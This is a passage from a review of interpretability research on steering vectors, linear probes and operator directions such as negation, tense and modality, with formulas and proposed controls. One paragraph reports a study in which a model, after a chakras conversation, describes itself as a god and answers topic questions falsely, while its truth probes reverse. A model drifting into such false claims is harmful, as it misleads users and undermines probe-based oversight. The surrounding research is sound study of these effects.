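Even a single vector can help on average but do nothing, or do harm, on particular inputs. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated why, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences for individual training pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the two classes were well separated along the vector. The vectors Braun built from seven kinds of prompt pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so a vector that works isn't necessarily the only direction for a behaviour.

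Bhattarai and Alhanai measure separation by a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{SNR}=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^+)+\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

where μ is the difference-in-means vector and the traces in the denominator measure how much the activations vary within each class. In artificial data with a known true direction, this ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely μ matched that direction. That would explain why the ratio predicts steering in real models.

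An operator's individual effects can align fairly well with their average even when that average misses its effect on truth. If "not" always changes a polarity coordinate by −2, but changes a truth coordinate by −2 and +2 equally often, the changes in truth average out to zero, as in the door example. Every individual change still has a cosine of 0.71 with the average, entirely because of the shared change in polarity.

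*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses a different predictor, the share of prompts for which the logit lens already ranks the right answer first at a given layer. Across 24 concepts with two answer classes each, the peak share had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the strongest steering effect in five models. Billa distinguishes concepts the model hasn't yet represented, which no method can steer, from those that are present but not aligned with the output. A simple difference vector fails on the second kind, though a nonlinear method might work. In Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens detected none of five kinds of answer before the later layers, and steering at the middle layer didn't affect them.

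Operator vectors show nearly the reverse pattern. Negation vectors work in early and middle layers, and function vectors stop working about two-thirds of the way through the model, roughly where Billa's vectors start to work in Gemma. This is probably because Billa's vectors make one particular answer more likely. For "The opposite of hot is", such a vector might favour "cold", but it wouldn't make the model give opposites of other words. A vector that signals which operation to perform has to come early enough for later layers to respond to it.

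### Letting the strength vary

If a fixed push suits some inputs and not others, the strength could depend on the input. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, keep a fixed steering direction d but learn a second vector c that sets the strength for each activation:

$$h' = h + (c\cdot h + c_0)\,d$$

With only ten example completions per task, this method did better on average than a fixed strength in all four models tested. It could also make one part of an output more positive and another more negative, which a fixed strength can't do.

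None of the 11 tasks involved an operator, but the formula could handle negation. Let d have length one, and set c = −2d and c₀ = 0. Then

$$h' = h - 2(d\cdot h)\,d$$

which turns a coordinate of +1 along d into −1 and a coordinate of −1 into +1, leaving everything else unchanged. Applying it twice restores the original. All the movement is along one line, yet the operation is a matrix and not a shift. Combining it with a "might" vector would also give different results in different orders, as the table for "might not" and "cannot" requires.

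However, success with this method would be weaker evidence about the direction. On several tasks, learned strengths allowed even a random direction or a single neuron to steer the model, though usually not as well. A fair comparison would need learned strengths for the random direction too.

### Concepts or likely answers

Yu, Li and colleagues (September 2026) argue in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that directions for correctness, safety and social bias follow the model's own probabilities. They define an answer's mass as the total probability of all continuations that give that answer. If they are right, a probe for correct answers detects answers with a large mass, which are often correct, rather than correctness itself.

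Their best evidence comes from separating correctness from likelihood. They trained probes on pairs of wrong answers, labelled only by which answer was more likely under the model. These probes still picked out correct answers on new questions, and on two of the test sets they did better than ranking answers by average log-probability. In Gemma-3-4B, a fixed vector built to favour correct answers instead favoured whichever answer was already likelier, even when it was wrong.

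Defenders of operator directions can reply that Yu and colleagues limit their hypothesis to behaviour in question answering and did not test grammar. A vector that only strengthened likely answers could hardly make a model translate "The door is open" with a negation, because that translation was very unlikely before steering. The vectors for event possibility also did well on sentence pairs where probability alone would give the wrong answer.

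The reply is weaker for truth directions, because true statements about familiar facts tend to be probable. It is also weaker for expressed uncertainty, because Yu and colleagues could predict from the last token of a question how concentrated the model's answers would be. That token is close to the position from which researchers took the uncertainty vector. In both cases, the useful examples are those in which applying the operator correctly leads to an answer to which the model assigns low probability.

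### Directions that reverse during a conversation

A direction that passes every test on short prompts can also come to mean something else later in a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes in Gemma 3-27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of reversed answers. The probes' scores reversed, placing non-factual answers on the factual side.

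Opposite day acts as a "not" applied to the whole conversation. The first probe had probably learned which answer the model was supposed to give, so Lampinen and colleagues trained a new one on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts. This is the same remedy as training a truth probe on both affirmative and negated sentences.

The new probe was still unreliable when they replayed two conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which the model praises the power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The probe's scores stayed roughly stable for general science questions but reversed for questions about the topic of the conversation. After the chakras conversation, the model's own accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to 0%, while its accuracy on general facts was still 95%.

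In a staged argument between two copies of a model, the scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed, which suggests that the scores depended on the role being played. Science-fiction stories had a much weaker effect, and the 4B model's scores changed little in either conversation.

The chakras conversation also reversed the effect of steering. A vector that pushed the model towards "yes" without a prior conversation pushed it towards "no" after that one, though it worked as intended after the conversation about consciousness. Two conversations are a small sample, and the study covered factuality and ethics rather than operators. A direction for polarity may be more reliable than one for truth, since "not" means the same whatever role a model is playing, but this would need to be tested in long conversations.

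### More than one dimension

Some features may need more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) used sparse autoencoders to search for such features and found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year. Its experiments indicated that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to work out, for example, which day comes four days after Friday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes the circle for weekdays. It compares all seven days after the same preceding text to check whether context explains the points that seem to lie between two days.

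Some operators could need more than one dimension. If three tenses are equally far apart, they form a triangle, which doesn't fit on a line. A modal word has both a strength ("might" or "must") and a sense (a rule or a conclusion from evidence), and these could vary along separate directions. Taking a difference in means always produces a single direction, so finding one doesn't show that the operator has only one dimension.

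### Four controls for an operator direction

A claim that a direction represents an operator should still hold when the wording or position changes, when the marker appears without the operator's meaning, and when the meaning is expressed without the marker. The table gives examples for three operators.

| Control | "Not" | Past tense | "Might" |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording | He never left | She went home | It may rain |
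| New position | She said he did not leave | The man who called is waiting | She thinks it might rain |
| Marker without the meaning | Not only did he leave, he slammed the door | If the train left tomorrow, we'd miss the wedding | He pushed with all his might |
| Meaning without the marker | He refused to leave | So yesterday the train leaves without me | There's a chance of rain |

Researchers' most common control is to test the vector on new wording. Nguyen and colleagues did this well, using new verbs and four additional languages, but they left out words like "never". To pass a control for position, the vector should work in a subordinate clause and change only that clause.

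French has a natural example of the third control. In "avant qu'il ne parte" ("before he leaves"), "ne" doesn't negate anything. Gemma's negation feature responds to "ne" in ordinary negated sentences, but Nguyen and colleagues excluded the non-negating use from their data. If the feature responded just as strongly to that use, it would be detecting the word rather than negation.

The fourth control needs carefully chosen verbs. Many verbs that imply a negation, such as "refuse" and "fail", also describe something unwelcome, so a probe could pick them out by their tone. "She avoided an accident" is a better example because it implies that the accident didn't happen, which is good news.
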